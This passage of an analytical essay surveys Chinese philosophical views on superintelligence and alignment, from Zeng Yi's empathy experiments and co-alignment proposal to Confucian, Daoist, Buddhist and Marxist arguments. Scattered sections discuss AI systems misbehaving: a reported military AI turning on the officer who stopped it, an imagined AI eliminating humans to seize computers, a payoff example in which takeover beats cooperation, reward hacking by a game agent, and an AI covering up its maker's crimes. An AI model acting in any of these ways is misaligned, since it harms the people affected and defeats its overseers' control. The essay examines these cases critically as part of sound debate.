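| Person in a vat on the path: rescued | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat off the path: rescued | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Person whose rescue needs a detour: rescued | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

With both parts, the agent usually saved the person and spared empty vats. An agent with only the damage penalty left people where they were. An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal freed the person 98.7% of the time (second row), but only because the vat was in its way. Judged on that layout alone, it would have seemed kind. Empathy DQN had a similar weakness and performed poorly when a rescue took it away from its route.

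An advantage of this kind of empathy is that the agent does not need to know what the other person wants, because most people can do more when they are free than when they are stuck. But the agent would also free someone who had locked himself in on purpose. And it judges other people by its own experience, which could be dangerous in a machine very unlike them. An AI that its owners routinely switched off and restored from a backup might learn that being switched off does no harm, and conclude that killing a person does no harm either.

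Both experiments are far from superintelligence. The network in the first has about 16,000 adjustable numbers, while large language models have hundreds of billions. None of the agents could change its own reward, persuade a supervisor or make a long plan. Tong and colleagues say that their setting is not complex enough and that their mechanism does not depend on the agent understanding human morality. In the laboratory's robot demonstration, a small humanoid robot called out "Stop it!" when a person bent another robot's arm, but it received signals directly from the other robot's joints and did not have to recognise the injury by sight.

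The distinction between understanding and empathy has some independent support. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), simulated agents needed food to stay well. They did not reliably share it when they could only perceive a partner's need, but they did when the partner's condition affected their own. This supports adding affective empathy to theory of mind, though the agents were simple and their designers had built in the link between them.

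### Zhao and Zeng on the self

Zeng thinks a machine cannot be moral without a sense of self, and wants it to learn morality from human society. Zhao Tingyang thinks self-awareness and human values are what make AI dangerous, so in his view Zeng's laboratory is working to create the danger. By Zeng's reasoning, Zhao would keep machines from ever becoming trustworthy.

Zhao and Zeng disagree partly because they use the word "self" differently. Zhao means the ability to reflect on one's own rules as a whole and replace them. Zeng starts with much simpler abilities. His slides describe robots that recognise themselves in a mirror, and a model that reproduces the rubber hand illusion, in which a person comes to feel that a fake hand is their own. A robot that can identify its own arm is no closer to rejecting its makers' rules, so Zhao has no reason to fear these projects in themselves.

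The real conflict arises later in the plan, where Zeng and colleagues want advanced AI to reflect on itself and rebuild its own safety boundaries as human values change. Zhao would say that a machine able to rebuild its boundaries could also remove them. In undated slides, Zeng himself warns that an AI that improves itself might change its goal or learn to cheat people. His answer is that empathy should come before this power. Nothing in Zhao's argument shows that this could not work, but Zeng's experiments do not test it, because none of his agents could reconsider its own empathy.

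They also fear different machines. Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* reports a November 2025 lecture in which Zeng imagined an AI that is ordered to finish a calculation by any means and eliminates humans to get all the computers for itself. This machine needs no self and resembles Bostrom's sand counter. Zeng also described what he called a true case, in which a military AI tried to attack the officer who was stopping it from destroying its targets. The case is poor evidence because it closely resembles a story that an American air force colonel told in 2023 and then explained was only a thought experiment. But the imagined calculation still shows why Zeng does not feel safe with a machine that lacks a self.

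Zeng and Zhao are closer on human values than they seem. Zeng does not want a machine to copy everything people value, and his team hopes that a superintelligence would learn kindness from human societies but discard their selfishness and bias. Zhao in effect doubts that anyone can separate the kindness from the rest. Current language models learn from both, and companies then train them to behave well. Researchers could test the question by training several models to have the same self-knowledge but different amounts of empathy, then letting each propose changes to its own rules. If the empathetic models kept protecting people, that would support Zeng, and if they dropped the protections as readily as the others, Zhao's warning would look much stronger.

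### What failure would mean if human values move

Ordinary alignment defines failure fairly clearly as a machine doing something people do not want. Under co-alignment, what people want may change too. Zeng and colleagues say there is "no guarantee" that AGI and superintelligence will live in harmony with humans, though they think successful co-alignment would give these systems good reasons to do so. Knowing whether that harmony would be worth having is the harder problem, since people might judge it by wants that had themselves changed.

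Suppose people and an AI disagree about how much humans should decide for themselves, on a scale from 0 to 100. People start at 90 and the AI at 10. Every year each side moves part of the way towards the other. If people close 5% of the gap each year and the AI closes 45%, they will end up agreeing on

(0.45 × 90 + 0.05 × 10) ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 82.

If the speeds are the other way round, they will agree on

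(0.05 × 90 + 0.45 × 10) ÷ (0.05 + 0.45) = 18.

The disagreement disappears equally fast in both cases. Someone who measured only harmony would count both as successes, though people give up most of what they wanted in the second. Zeng expects AI to adapt faster than humans, which would lead to the better result. But a superintelligence might be much better at changing human minds than humans are at changing its mind, and the list includes no principle for how far either side should adapt.

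Zeng could answer this objection by keeping some values fixed. His team already speaks of red lines that no AI may cross, such as human safety, and gives people the final decision. If those never change, a bad result is one that crosses a red line, and humans and AI can negotiate the rest. This proposal is much safer, but it is essentially ordinary alignment, in which people set the terms.

Another way is to judge how people's values change. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A change would then count as progress if wiser people would have made it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human ideas of a good life would converge on one coherent end point, and aims to help many people pursue different goals.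 *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) makes the more radical claim that human morality has never offered a coherent and stable objective. This claim supports Zeng's view that there is no fixed target, but also implies that humanity has no single set of values to bring to a negotiation with AI.

A simpler safeguard would be to require that people can change their minds again and undo what they approved. If a society let AI run its courts but could still take them back, it would at worst have made a mistake it could correct. If it could no longer take them back, nobody could find out whether its approval was genuine.

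Requiring both humans and AI to change also gives the plan more ways to fail. Zeng and colleagues accept that if either side fails, the whole plan fails. If the AI has an 80% chance of adapting well and humanity has a 50% chance, and the two are independent, the plan has a 40% chance of working. It would be better to depend on the AI alone to change, unless human change is necessary.

Zeng thinks symbiosis is necessary mainly because a superintelligence will learn from how people treat weaker creatures. In his 2025 lecture, he asked whether people who fear a powerful AI had ever thought of protecting ants. Buddhists and Confucians have their own grounds for such care, but Zeng's point also works as a prediction about training, since a system that learns from human records will learn how humans use their power. Treating animals better might therefore help a little, but it would not do much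 about a system that learned how people treat animals and did not follow their example.

### Wang and Ma's society of many intelligences

Wang and Ma use evolution and game theory to argue for a similar goal. They divide possible futures into two kinds of society. In a "homo-intelligence" society, only one kind of advanced intelligence exists at a time, each new kind destroys the one before it, and whatever one side gains the other loses. In a "hetero-intelligence" society, several kinds live together and all can gain. They list nine candidates for these kinds, including enhanced people, robots, swarms, and minds that exist only in virtual worlds. They want humanity to move from the first society to the second before superintelligence arrives.

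The distinction is useful, but they don't specify what each side would gain or lose, and the argument depends on this. Suppose cooperation gives people 10 and a superintelligence 10, while a takeover gives people nothing and the machine 15. Both sides gain from cooperation, and it produces a larger total than a takeover, but the machine would still do better by taking over. To make cooperation stable, people would have to offer the machine more than the 15 it could get from a takeover.

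The evolution of mitochondria also gives reason for concern. Mitochondria, which power human cells, descend from free-living bacteria that entered another cell more than a billion years ago. Both partners have flourished, and biologists regard their union as one of the great successes of symbiosis. But mitochondria have lost nearly all their genes and can no longer live alone. People could likewise lose their independence in a successful partnership with AI.

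Wang and Ma's case for the moral standing of AI starts from the American philosopher John Searle's theory that people create facts such as money and marriage by declaring that one thing counts as another. They argue that humans gave themselves moral standing in this way, and that a self-aware AI could do the same. But Searle's theory also requires other people to accept the declaration. A person can't turn his own notes into money just by declaring that they are money. People would also have to accept an AI's declaration, and whether they should is the question Wang and Ma set out to answer.

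They recommend legislation, independent ethics committees, and giving AI a sense of compassion as early as possible, which is close to Zeng's plan. But they also ask people to give up the position that AI may only obey. Xia, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise wants to replace value alignment with "value symbiosis", based on the principles of mutual benefit and mutual recognition.

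Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a reason why a machine might need people, which Wang and Ma do not. He argues that an intelligence improves less and less by thinking about itself, and has to interact with the world to learn more. He therefore expects a "global brain" made up of billions of people and their machines, rather than a single machine that improves itself alone. If he is right, an AI that got rid of humanity would lose a large part of its own mind. But an AI could also interact with the world through robots and automated laboratories, and it would need people less as these improved.

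### Western versions of mutual adjustment

Like Zeng, Salib and Goldstein would offer AI something in return for safety. They compared conflict between humans and AI to a prisoner's dilemma and proposed letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, because a machine that can trade has something to lose from a war. Their reason for granting rights is human safety, so it applies even if the machine feels nothing. Zeng also wants people to respect an AI's dignity and privacy because it is an intelligent being. His view would still protect a machine that had nothing to trade, but it depends on the doubtful premise that such machines would be alive.

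*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) studies whether a superintelligence could be a legal person. One risk it identifies, which it calls "ontological", is that laws that assume only humans are intelligent would need to be reinterpreted. Zeng accepts this in his principle of legal adaptation, which calls on people to write new laws but does not specify which ones. The principle at least avoids assuming that the legal order will adjust by itself, which *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls naive. The new laws would be hard to draft. For example, Zeng, Lu and Sun want AI to help make the rules of the shared society, but an AI that could copy itself a billion times could win a vote in which each copy counted as one voter.

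The same vocabulary can also lead to opposite advice. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) proposes cooperative coexistence with a superintelligence that aligns itself, which sounds much like Zeng's proposal. But it recommends that suitable countries speed up AI development so that an authoritarian government does not win the race. In Italy, *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI* (Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi, 2024) uses the idea of symbiosis to put humans back at the centre of AI governance, whereas Zeng wants to move them away from it.

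Empathy has Western advocates as well. In *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, Gonier and Adduci (2023) argue from brain science that a machine needs empathy to make moral decisions. Zeng's team bases its mechanism on the same science and on an evolutionary account of how morality grew out of mammals' care for their young. By the dependence test, the mechanism does not depend on a Chinese premise. The story of Sima Guang's vat is not essential either, since a child in a locked car would pose the same problem. The idea of harmony matters more to the goal than to the mechanism, because it gives Zeng a reason to want AI as a partner even if people could keep it as a tool. But he finds that idea in Japan and Africa as well as in China.

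### Slowing down without giving up

In February 2026 Peng Fei of *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng about the call to prohibit superintelligence. In the excerpts *China Daily* published, Zeng hoped a superintelligence would be "superaltruistic" but asked what would happen if it turned out "super-malevolent". He wanted developers to build safety into a model from the start, as if into its genes, and not to weaken safeguards for fear that they would make it less capable. He thought repeated attacks, defences and tests could deal with familiar problems such as leaks of private data and disinformation. But he thought training on human feedback would probably not work on a superintelligence, which would have to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism on its own.

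He also warned against an arms race. A single country might build the first superintelligence, he said, but making it safe for all humanity would take worldwide cooperation. He called for an effective international institution and said that the countries with the most advanced AI have the greatest duty to prevent reckless development. His advice was to "slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety.

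This is milder than the prohibition in the October 2025 statement. Unlike the statement, it also doesn't require scientific agreement or public support, so a company could claim that it has already laid Zeng's foundation for safety. His caution suits his research, because agents that rescue people on a small grid are far from ready to guide a superintelligence. But a permanent ban would rule out the last stage of his plan, which needs AGI or superintelligence to revise values jointly with humans. People would therefore have to build such a system before they could find out whether co-alignment works.

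## Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist arguments

Zeng Yi took his ideal of harmony from several cultures at once. Other writers start from a single Chinese tradition and ask what it implies about AI. Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, claims that these traditions also explain why there has been "much less panic" in China than in the West about existential risks. Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, offers three explanations:

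1. **Humans do not stand above nature.** Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism give humans no supreme position in the universe, and people have always lived with beings that surpass them in some ways. A more capable machine would therefore be nothing extraordinary.
2. **Change is normal.** The *Book of Changes* teaches that reality is constant change, Daoists adapt to circumstances, and Buddhists regard everything as impermanent. People raised on these ideas expect upheaval, so a machine age alarms them less.
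3. **The remedy begins with self-cultivation.** In all three traditions, a good society starts with individuals who examine and restrain themselves. People without this discipline cannot build morally sound machines, so they should respond to the danger by improving themselves.

The argument about nature is flawed because humans can be in danger whatever their rank among species. Rabbits do not dominate other animals, but they still have good reason to fear foxes. Someone who regards humans as one species among many can still object to human extinction, and may object even more if a superintelligence wipes out other species too. Song also draws a less relaxed conclusion from the same premise. She says that AI is not a natural development, so respect for natural ways of life should guide it and sometimes suppress it.

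Scholars also disagree about the premise that Chinese thought is not human-centred. In *Humanism, Post-humanism and Transhumanism in Transcultural Perspective* (2023), a special issue of *Asian Studies*, Hans-Georg Moeller describes an early Confucian "human supremacy" that Daoists attacked. In the same issue, Mateusz Janik shows that Zhu Xi, the leading Confucian of the Song dynasty, considered humans exceptional. Xunzi called humans the noblest beings under heaven because only they have a sense of what is right. When a stable burned down, Confucius asked whether anyone was hurt and did not ask about the horses. Song herself admits that human-centred thinking is still prevalent in rapidly industrializing China, so its absence is unlikely to be what keeps people calm.

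Accepting change might explain why someone is calm about superintelligence, but it is no reason to think the danger is small. Song quotes Richard Wilhelm, a German missionary who translated the *Book of Changes*: "There is no situation without a way out." That may be true of bad harvests and lost wars, but not of extinction, because nobody would be left to look for a way out.

Self-cultivation doesn't explain calm about superintelligence. If people must become wise before they can build safe machines, and companies are already building machines, alarm would be reasonable. Self-cultivation has some merit as advice, because language models learn from what people write and do. But a kind engineer could still build a dangerous machine by mistake, such as Bostrom's sand-counting machine.

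### "Less panic" and the nine essays

Song gives no survey or count to support the claim that there is less panic in China. The best-known figures come from a 2022 Ipsos poll, in which 78% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, against 35% of Americans. But Ipsos surveyed the general public about products and services, so its figures don't show how worried philosophers are about extinction. Decades of rapid economic growth, rather than Confucian thought, could also explain the difference.

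Song mentions that many of the philosophers do not believe machines will surpass humans. This is a simpler reason to be calm about superintelligence, and it would apply whatever they thought about nature or change.

*Intelligence and Wisdom* (Song, 2021), a collection of essays by nine philosophers, is better evidence, at least about how Chinese traditions work in practice.

| Author | Starting point | Main point about AI |
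|---|---|---|
| Gan Chunsong | Confucian | Conscious robots might pursue their own goals at people's expense |
| Li Chenyang | Confucian | AI will end humanity's claim to be unique, and people should accept this |
| Stephen Angle | Confucian | AI might help people to examine themselves and become more virtuous |
| Robin Wang | Daoist philosophy | AI is good only if it brings people closer to the Dao |
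| Gai Fei | Daoist religion | Superintelligence could help people to reach immortality |
| Liu Fenghe | Buddhist | Machines cannot be conscious, and people should seek enlightenment |
| Roger Ames | The *Book of Changes* | Everything exists through its relations with other things |
| Zhang Xianglong | Phenomenology (the study of experience) and Eastern philosophies of mind | Deep learning contains "seeds of consciousness", and human kindness should tame it |
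| Zhao Tingyang | His own philosophy | People should stop developing AI that could reflect on itself |

Gan and Zhao see conscious AI as a threat to humanity, and Gai is clearly enthusiastic. The other six neither panic nor offer much reassurance. Song's explanations suggest a different pattern, though nine invited authors cannot represent Chinese philosophy as a whole.

The Berggruen Institute lists further contributors to the Chinese edition in a press release, including Daniel A. Bell, who compares Marxist and Confucian views, and Yao Zhongqiu. In his title, Yao calls AI "my companion" (吾与也), the phrase the Confucian Zhang Zai used for all things.

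### Why Confucians worry about care robots

Song finds Confucians the most alarmed of the three groups, mainly because of what AI might do to families and the care of the elderly. The argument behind this alarm has four steps:

1. Family roles make people who they are and teach them to care for others.
2. People learn to care by doing it themselves.
3. A machine that takes over the caring takes away the practice.
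4. It therefore damages morality at its source, even if everyone is healthy and comfortable.

Suppose a robot bathes an old man, brings his medicine and laughs at his stories. His daughter sees that he is fine and visits less often. Confucius would object. He complained that people in his day thought feeding their parents made them good children, although they fed their dogs and horses too. He said they lacked reverence, which the robot lets the daughter stop practising.

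In *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development* (2026), Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, apply this worry to design. They say that care robots should not reduce old people's contact with others or let their children and carers shirk their duties. They also want companion robots for children to leave plenty of time with adults. *Confucian Philosophy Revitalized in the Digital Era* extends the worry to chatbots, warning that they could make family relationships superficial.

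The same concern for the family can be a reason to welcome machines. An essay from Georgetown University's Berkley Center combines the Confucian ideal of humane relationships, starting in the family, with Marx's hope that machines will do the necessary labour. If a robot did the old man's laundry, his daughter could spend the afternoon talking to him. Whether the robot helps her care for him or excuses her from it depends on which tasks express affection. Bathing a parent may well express affection, but doing laundry probably doesn't.

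By the dependence test, the argument depends on its Confucian premise, because someone who cared only about the old man's health and comfort would have no complaint about the robot. But the premise also appears in Western philosophy. The American philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2011, from Western virtue ethics, that robots could deprive carers of the chance to become better people.

The argument applies to machines that already exist, or nearly do. An argument about extinction also needs premises about what a superintelligence could do, what goals it would have and whether anyone could stop it. A theory of the family doesn't supply these. It can explain why extinction would be terrible, since every family line would end, but it can't establish how likely extinction is.

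Gan fears that AI and biotechnology will disrupt natural conception and birth, and with them the Confucian ideal of a society based on kinship. He also fears that conscious robots might define their own goals in life and use their physical and mental superiority to protect those goals. Only the first fear depends on Confucian ideas.

His remedy is more distinctively Confucian. If people cannot avoid living with conscious machines, he wants those machines to be capable of family affection. Geoffrey Hinton similarly suggested in 2025 that AI be given maternal instincts. But Confucian affection is strongest towards one's own family, and a machine's closest relatives might be the other copies of itself. In the *Analects*, Confucius approves of a son who covers up his father's theft of a sheep. An AI with the same loyalty might cover up its maker's crimes, or those of another AI.

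### Whether a machine could hold a role

Li Chenyang would start by treating AI as a "thing" in Mencius's scheme, something to appreciate and use. He would give it a higher place if it could make ethical decisions. He does not think AI would need to be human to earn that place, because he expects it to copy any trait people consider unique to themselves. For example, Mencius said humans have a heart that cannot bear to see suffering, and Li replies that engineers can program a machine to stop when it detects suffering. Xunzi said humans can form a society, and Li replies that military robots can coordinate.

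These examples show only that machines can copy human conduct. Mencius was describing the alarm anyone would feel on seeing a child about to fall into a well. A lift door stops when it touches someone's hand, without feeling anything.

Confucians could define a role by either conduct or feeling. Confucius said that a ruler should be a ruler and a father a father, which implies that people hold a role properly only if they fulfil its duties. By that standard, a robot that did everything a good nurse does could be a nurse. But he also complained that people who feed their parents without reverence do no more for them than they do for dogs and horses, which implies that a child's role requires reverence as well as care. A daughter's role also depends on the past, since her parents looked after her before she looked after them. For these reasons, a robot could more easily be a nurse than a daughter.

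In her introduction to the volume, Song favours a test that the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 2018 to replace Turing's. To pass, a machine would have to give a person at home enough physical and mental help to live independently and with dignity. This is harder than passing for human in a written conversation, and it measures something people need. But a robot could pass even if the rest of the family grew distant, so the test would not settle the Confucian worry. Song has since proposed treating AI systems as "companions" within a human ethical order, in a chapter of the Berggruen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Relations*.

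Giving a machine a role might make it safer if people could hold it to its duties. A hospital can dismiss a bad nurse, and Mencius thought a tyrant had forfeited the title of king, so killing him was not regicide. A superintelligence that neglected its duties would also forfeit its title, but people might have no way to remove it from power.

### The gardener and the "machine heart"

Daoists seek to follow the natural course of things, without forcing them. The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, applies this to technology in a story about an old gardener who fetches water from a well in a jar. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, tells him about the well-sweep, a pivoted pole with a bucket that could water a hundred plots a day with little effort. The gardener laughs and says he already knows about it, but would be ashamed to use it.

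He argues that people who have machines will have machine affairs, meaning work that they arrange around the machines. These affairs will give them a machine heart (机心), a scheming, calculating frame of mind. A machine heart spoils their simplicity, which unsettles their spirit, and then the Dao will no longer support them.

The gardener's jar is also a tool, so he needs to explain why it has not given him a machine heart. He could say that the jar leaves his work much as it was, whereas the well-sweep would lead him to count how many plots he waters per day. This is somewhat plausible, but the effect would depend on the person and on how the machine's use is rewarded.

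A modern example is the economist Joshua Gans's parenting, which D'Ambrosio, a philosopher at East China Normal University in Shanghai, criticizes in the same issue of Asian Studies. Gans gave his daughter a sweet whenever she helped her little brother to use the toilet. She began making her brother drink as much water as possible. D'Ambrosio compares her with a football-playing computer program whose designers gave it a small reward for possession of the ball. It learned to vibrate next to the ball and did little else. The girl had acquired something like a machine heart without using any machine, because she had learned to exploit the system of rewards her father designed.

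The gardener's argument supports only personal restraint. He refuses the well-sweep for the sake of his own character and doesn't try to stop his neighbours from using one. If they built a superintelligence, his simplicity would not protect him. The argument is more useful against gradual dependence on AI, which each person can partly resist alone.

Li Chenyang draws the opposite conclusion from the same story. He agrees that new technology takes people away from their original state, but thinks this is bad only if that state was essential to being human. Since he denies that humans have an essence, he thinks people should celebrate the change. But the change could still be bad, because people can lose something valuable that was never essential to them, such as their eyesight or a close friend.

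The *Zhuangzi* does not clearly take the gardener's side either. When Zigong tells Confucius what happened, Confucius says the gardener knows one thing but not a second, and looks after what is inside him but not what is outside. Interpreters disagree about whether this is praise or mockery.

Without the story, the prediction that machines make people calculating would need evidence from psychology, which could be found. The judgement that simplicity matters more than watering a hundred plots is harder to replace. It is characteristic of Daoism, but Rousseau and the Amish have also valued simplicity above convenience.

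### Immortals and unpredictable patterns

Gai Fei, drawing on the Daoist religion and its immortals, is much less worried about superintelligence. She thinks a superintelligence, conscious or not, could help people transcend their limits sooner. She suggests that heaven might even need a new category, "Digital Celestials". She doubts that putting human values into a superintelligence would be productive, because humans know so little about how consciousness arises.

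This argument easily passes the dependence test, because her optimism rests entirely on the immortals. It is also one of the weakest. The immortals of Daoist religion usually gain their powers through long discipline, whereas a machine could be powerful without any. The religion also has many demons, and its priests perform exorcisms. A believer used to superhuman beings would therefore want to know whether the machine was more like an immortal or a demon.

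Robin Wang, who writes about Daoism as a philosophy, is more cautious. She thinks AI would be at odds with the Dao if it cut people off from the natural world or destroyed them, but she would welcome technology that brought them closer to nature. She also doubts that machines will soon have human-like intelligence, which she thinks must cope with constant change, an unpredictable future and order that emerges without a plan. Her doubts look weaker now that the agents that attacked Hugging Face have organized themselves in a way nobody planned.

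*A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises* also discusses unpredictability. It questions the hope that algorithms with enough data can forecast human behaviour and make ethics more objective, and it extends the same caution to plans for aligning a superintelligence with human values. Daoist texts accept that the world has patterns, so they do not rule out all prediction, but they give a reason to distrust plans that work only if every forecast is right. That distrust is sensible when planning for superintelligence, and people could adopt it without knowing any Daoist philosophy.

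### Cook Ding and the smart knife

Wang and Zhang base their account of AI on another story from the *Zhuangzi*. Cook Ding cuts up oxen so skilfully that his blade passes through the gaps between the joints and hardly wears. He says he loves the Dao (the Way), which goes beyond technique. Wang and Zhang take from this the principle of governing technique by the Way (以道驭术).

Wang and Zhang imagine a smart knife that detects every bone and sinew and cuts better than Ding. It would be expensive to build and repair, and farmers would have to send their oxen to a central slaughterhouse to make full use of it. It would also deprive Ding of work that benefits his body and mind. Wang and Zhang distinguish a "small Way", which covers only the worker, the tool and the ox, from a "great Way", which also covers society, nature, morality and health. The knife might fail by the standards of the great Way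 even if it is excellent by those of the small Way.

The objections about cost are weak, because most oxen already go to central slaughterhouses and smart knives might become cheap. The value of the work to the worker is a stronger objection. Wang and Zhang also consider a farmer whose only remaining task is to press a switch, and who may need a gym to stay healthy. But many people who cut up oxen for a living would gladly let a machine do it, and Cook Ding, an exceptional craftsman, may not be typical of them.

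They borrow another example from the American philosopher Carl Mitcham. A child learning calligraphy with a brush can feel as if she is holding her ancestors' hands. Mitcham asks whose hand she would be holding if the brush wrote beautiful characters by itself. This example is more convincing than the knife example, because people practise calligraphy partly for the practice itself.

Wang and Zhang also draw practical advice from governing by the Way. They want experts to assess every line of AI research in advance and stop some. They also suggest looking for early signs of trouble, such as a company that keeps asking users to give it personal data and waive its liability. These are good suggestions, but they hardly depend on Zhuangzi. The Way adds a reminder to consider everything together, but Wang and Zhang take the idea that people must remain useful from the American mathematician Norbert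 Wiener. They also acknowledge that "responsible innovation", already popular in many countries, offers a model for advance assessment.

They reject the fear that AI might rule people, and think it comes from treating AI as a god. In their view, AI imitates the left half of the brain and the slow, deliberate thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "System 2". They argue that it therefore cannot replace the fast, intuitive thinking of "System 1", which they associate with the right half and with the traditional Chinese idea of the heart-mind (心).

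The comparison is doubtful. Neuroscientists do not divide intuition and logic so neatly between the two halves of the brain, and AI researchers have more often compared neural networks to System 1, because these networks recognize patterns quickly without explicit reasoning. Even if AI lacked human intuition, this would not make people safe. A machine could take control by planning well, and planning is mostly the slow thinking that Wang and Zhang say AI can imitate.

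### What Buddhism implies if machines can suffer

Buddhist compassion covers a machine only if the machine can suffer. If it can, a company that made a million copies of one system work without rest would be wronging a million beings. A superintelligence that killed everyone would be a disaster whether or not machines can suffer, so Buddhist compassion gives no reason to be calm about extinction.

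Liu Fenghe is sure that a machine cannot be conscious. He argues that only Being, his term for the unchanging source of everything in the universe, can produce consciousness. In his view, human consciousness is a temporary expression of Being and can't produce consciousness, so a machine that people design can't have any.

But Liu also says that Being expresses itself in everything, including animals, minerals and AI. He needs to explain why it could not express itself as consciousness in a machine. Parents do not produce their child's consciousness by thinking about it either, yet the child is conscious. His argument depends entirely on its Buddhist premises, and the conclusion doesn't follow even if they are true.

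Liu describes AI as unselfish and unconscious, and says that if machines harmed people, the harmful agents would be the humans behind them. Buddhism traces much wrongdoing to people's attachment to a self, so Liu may find it hard to see how something without a self, such as the sand-counting machine, could be dangerous.

He is calm even about the worst case, because he believes that humanity and its world will end one day whether or not anyone builds intelligent machines, and that Being itself can never end. He says the enlightened would be unfazed if AI harmed humankind. He therefore advises neither promoting AI strenuously nor rejecting it outright.

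This argument would justify calm about almost anything. A famine does not harm Being either, but Buddhists still feed the hungry. Liu agrees that enlightened people would help others and use AI for everyone's benefit. Accepting impermanence may help someone face a danger without panic, as Stoic philosophers in Greece and Rome also taught, but it does not make the danger acceptable.

Buddhist doctrine offers a reason to prevent human extinction. Scriptures teach that a human birth is a rare opportunity for enlightenment, because animals understand too little and gods are too comfortable. They compare the odds to those of a blind turtle that surfaces once a century and puts its head through a floating yoke. If humanity died out, beings might be reborn in other forms, but they would lose a precious route to liberation. Liu does not make this argument. It follows from Buddhist premises more directly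 than his calm does, but it has little force without them.

Buddhists can also distinguish intelligence from wisdom. Cheng (2026), in *Reconsidering Intelligence*, separates both artificial and human intelligence from prajñā, the insight into reality that Buddhists seek. On this view, a machine could surpass everyone at solving problems without becoming wise. This resembles Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, although the Buddhist distinction is much older. Buddhists would expect a machine with prajñā to be compassionate, but nobody knows how to build one.

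### Opposite conclusions from the same traditions

Quoting a tradition does little to show which conclusion about AI is right if the tradition can support either one. Confucian ideas about the family can be a reason to reject care robots or to let machines do the chores, and Daoism can support both the gardener and the Digital Celestials. Commentators also use the traditions for national purposes. Asia Times' *China's cultural advantage in the AI age* (2025) claims that the most culturally prepared societies will be best placed to steer superintelligence, and that China's Confucian and Daoist heritage makes it one of them. Yet Gan, who knows that heritage well, is horrified by the prospect of conscious machines.

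D'Ambrosio has an answer to this kind of criticism. He thinks Chinese philosophy can change how people approach the problems of AI and which questions they ask, though he does not expect it to solve them. AI researchers usually consult analytic philosophers, who also tend to break a problem into separate parts and look for a general rule. He compares consulting them to looking in a mirror that is only slightly unfamiliar. Early Chinese philosophers instead considered a person's relationships, feelings and circumstances together, and taught by example.

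D'Ambrosio's best illustration is the "37% rule", a mathematical method for choosing from a series of options. A person who has decided how long to search spends the first 37% of that time only looking, then takes the first option better than any seen in that period. Brian Christian and Tom Griffiths suggest that the rule could help people choose a flat or a spouse. D'Ambrosio objects that it doesn't help people decide what to look for in a spouse, which is the question that matters.

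The same objection applies to raising children. Christian suggests correcting the girl with the sweets by penalizing her enough to cancel the reward. D'Ambrosio replies that everyone could see, without any calculation, that she had gone wrong. Parents who make a child say "thank you" hope that she will become grateful, and are not trying to balance her incentives. For a superintelligence, this would mean asking what character its training produces as well as which actions the training rewards.

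This is a good reply, since a question can be useful without an answer. But people still have to decide whether to build a superintelligence, and better questions may leave them just as divided. The flexibility that D'Ambrosio admires could also be dangerous in a machine. He quotes a line from the *Analects* in which Confucius says there is nothing he must do and nothing he must not do. A sage may be trustworthy without fixed rules, but few engineers would want a superintelligence to act without them before they knew it had a sage's judgment.

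D'Ambrosio acknowledges that other traditions, including Western ones, could help in similar ways. Aristotle, for instance, thought that ethics could not be as exact as mathematics and that people become good through practice. The AI research that D'Ambrosio finds closest to the Chinese approach is by Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley. Like the robot in *The Off-Switch Game*, Russell's proposed machine would be uncertain what people prefer and would learn this from what they do. Russell developed this mathematical proposal without drawing on Confucius.

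## Marxist arguments about alienated labour and machines as subjects

Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist writers mostly discuss how people should live with machines, while Marxists start by asking who owns them. The usual argument from China's schools of Marxism has five steps:

1. Machines are products of human labour and have no interests of their own.
2. The good or harm they do therefore depends on how people use them.
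3. How people use them depends on who owns them and what the owners want to produce.
4. Under capitalism the owners want profit, so AI takes away jobs, concentrates wealth and makes wars more likely.
5. Under socialism AI belongs to society, which uses it for everyone's benefit, so the serious dangers disappear.

The argument follows a passage in *Capital* where Marx says that a machine in itself shortens working hours and lightens work, but capitalists use it to lengthen the day and speed the work up. An article on the news site Huanqiu (2018) concluded from this passage that Marx would probably have rejected the idea of machines ruling humans. Xiao Feng, in *《资本论》的机器观对理解人工智能应用的多重启示* (Lessons from *Capital*'s View of Machines for AI), compares the fear of AI with workers' earlier fear of machinery. Some of those workers smashed looms, and Marx thought they still had to learn to attack the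 way society used the machines instead.

### Yuan Wei on practice

Yuan, who teaches at Sun Yat-sen University, defends the first step. He thinks people who fear that AI will rule them, including Zhao Tingyang, tacitly assume that it is a kind of person with greater abilities. He replies with the Marxist concept of practice (实践), the activity by which people deliberately change the world and, in doing so, themselves. Marx's example was that even the worst architect, unlike the best bee, imagines the house before building it.

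Practice in this sense requires a purpose, imagination, needs, and awareness of what one is doing. Yuan thinks AI has none of these. A program carries out instructions, and a program that learns does so within the limits of its algorithm. AI does not even have an animal's need for food. He therefore calls AI "machine 2.0".

Yuan also uses Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols. He answers written questions as well as a native speaker would, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. In the same way, Yuan says, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without knowing that it was playing Go.

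But it did beat him. Searle's argument is about understanding, and he grants that the room's answers may be perfect. If the room gave perfect instructions for seizing a power grid, it would be dangerous even though nobody inside understood them. Yuan shows at most that AI is not human. To conclude that it cannot surpass or rule people, he also needs the premise that only something capable of practice could overpower them, and he gives no argument for that.

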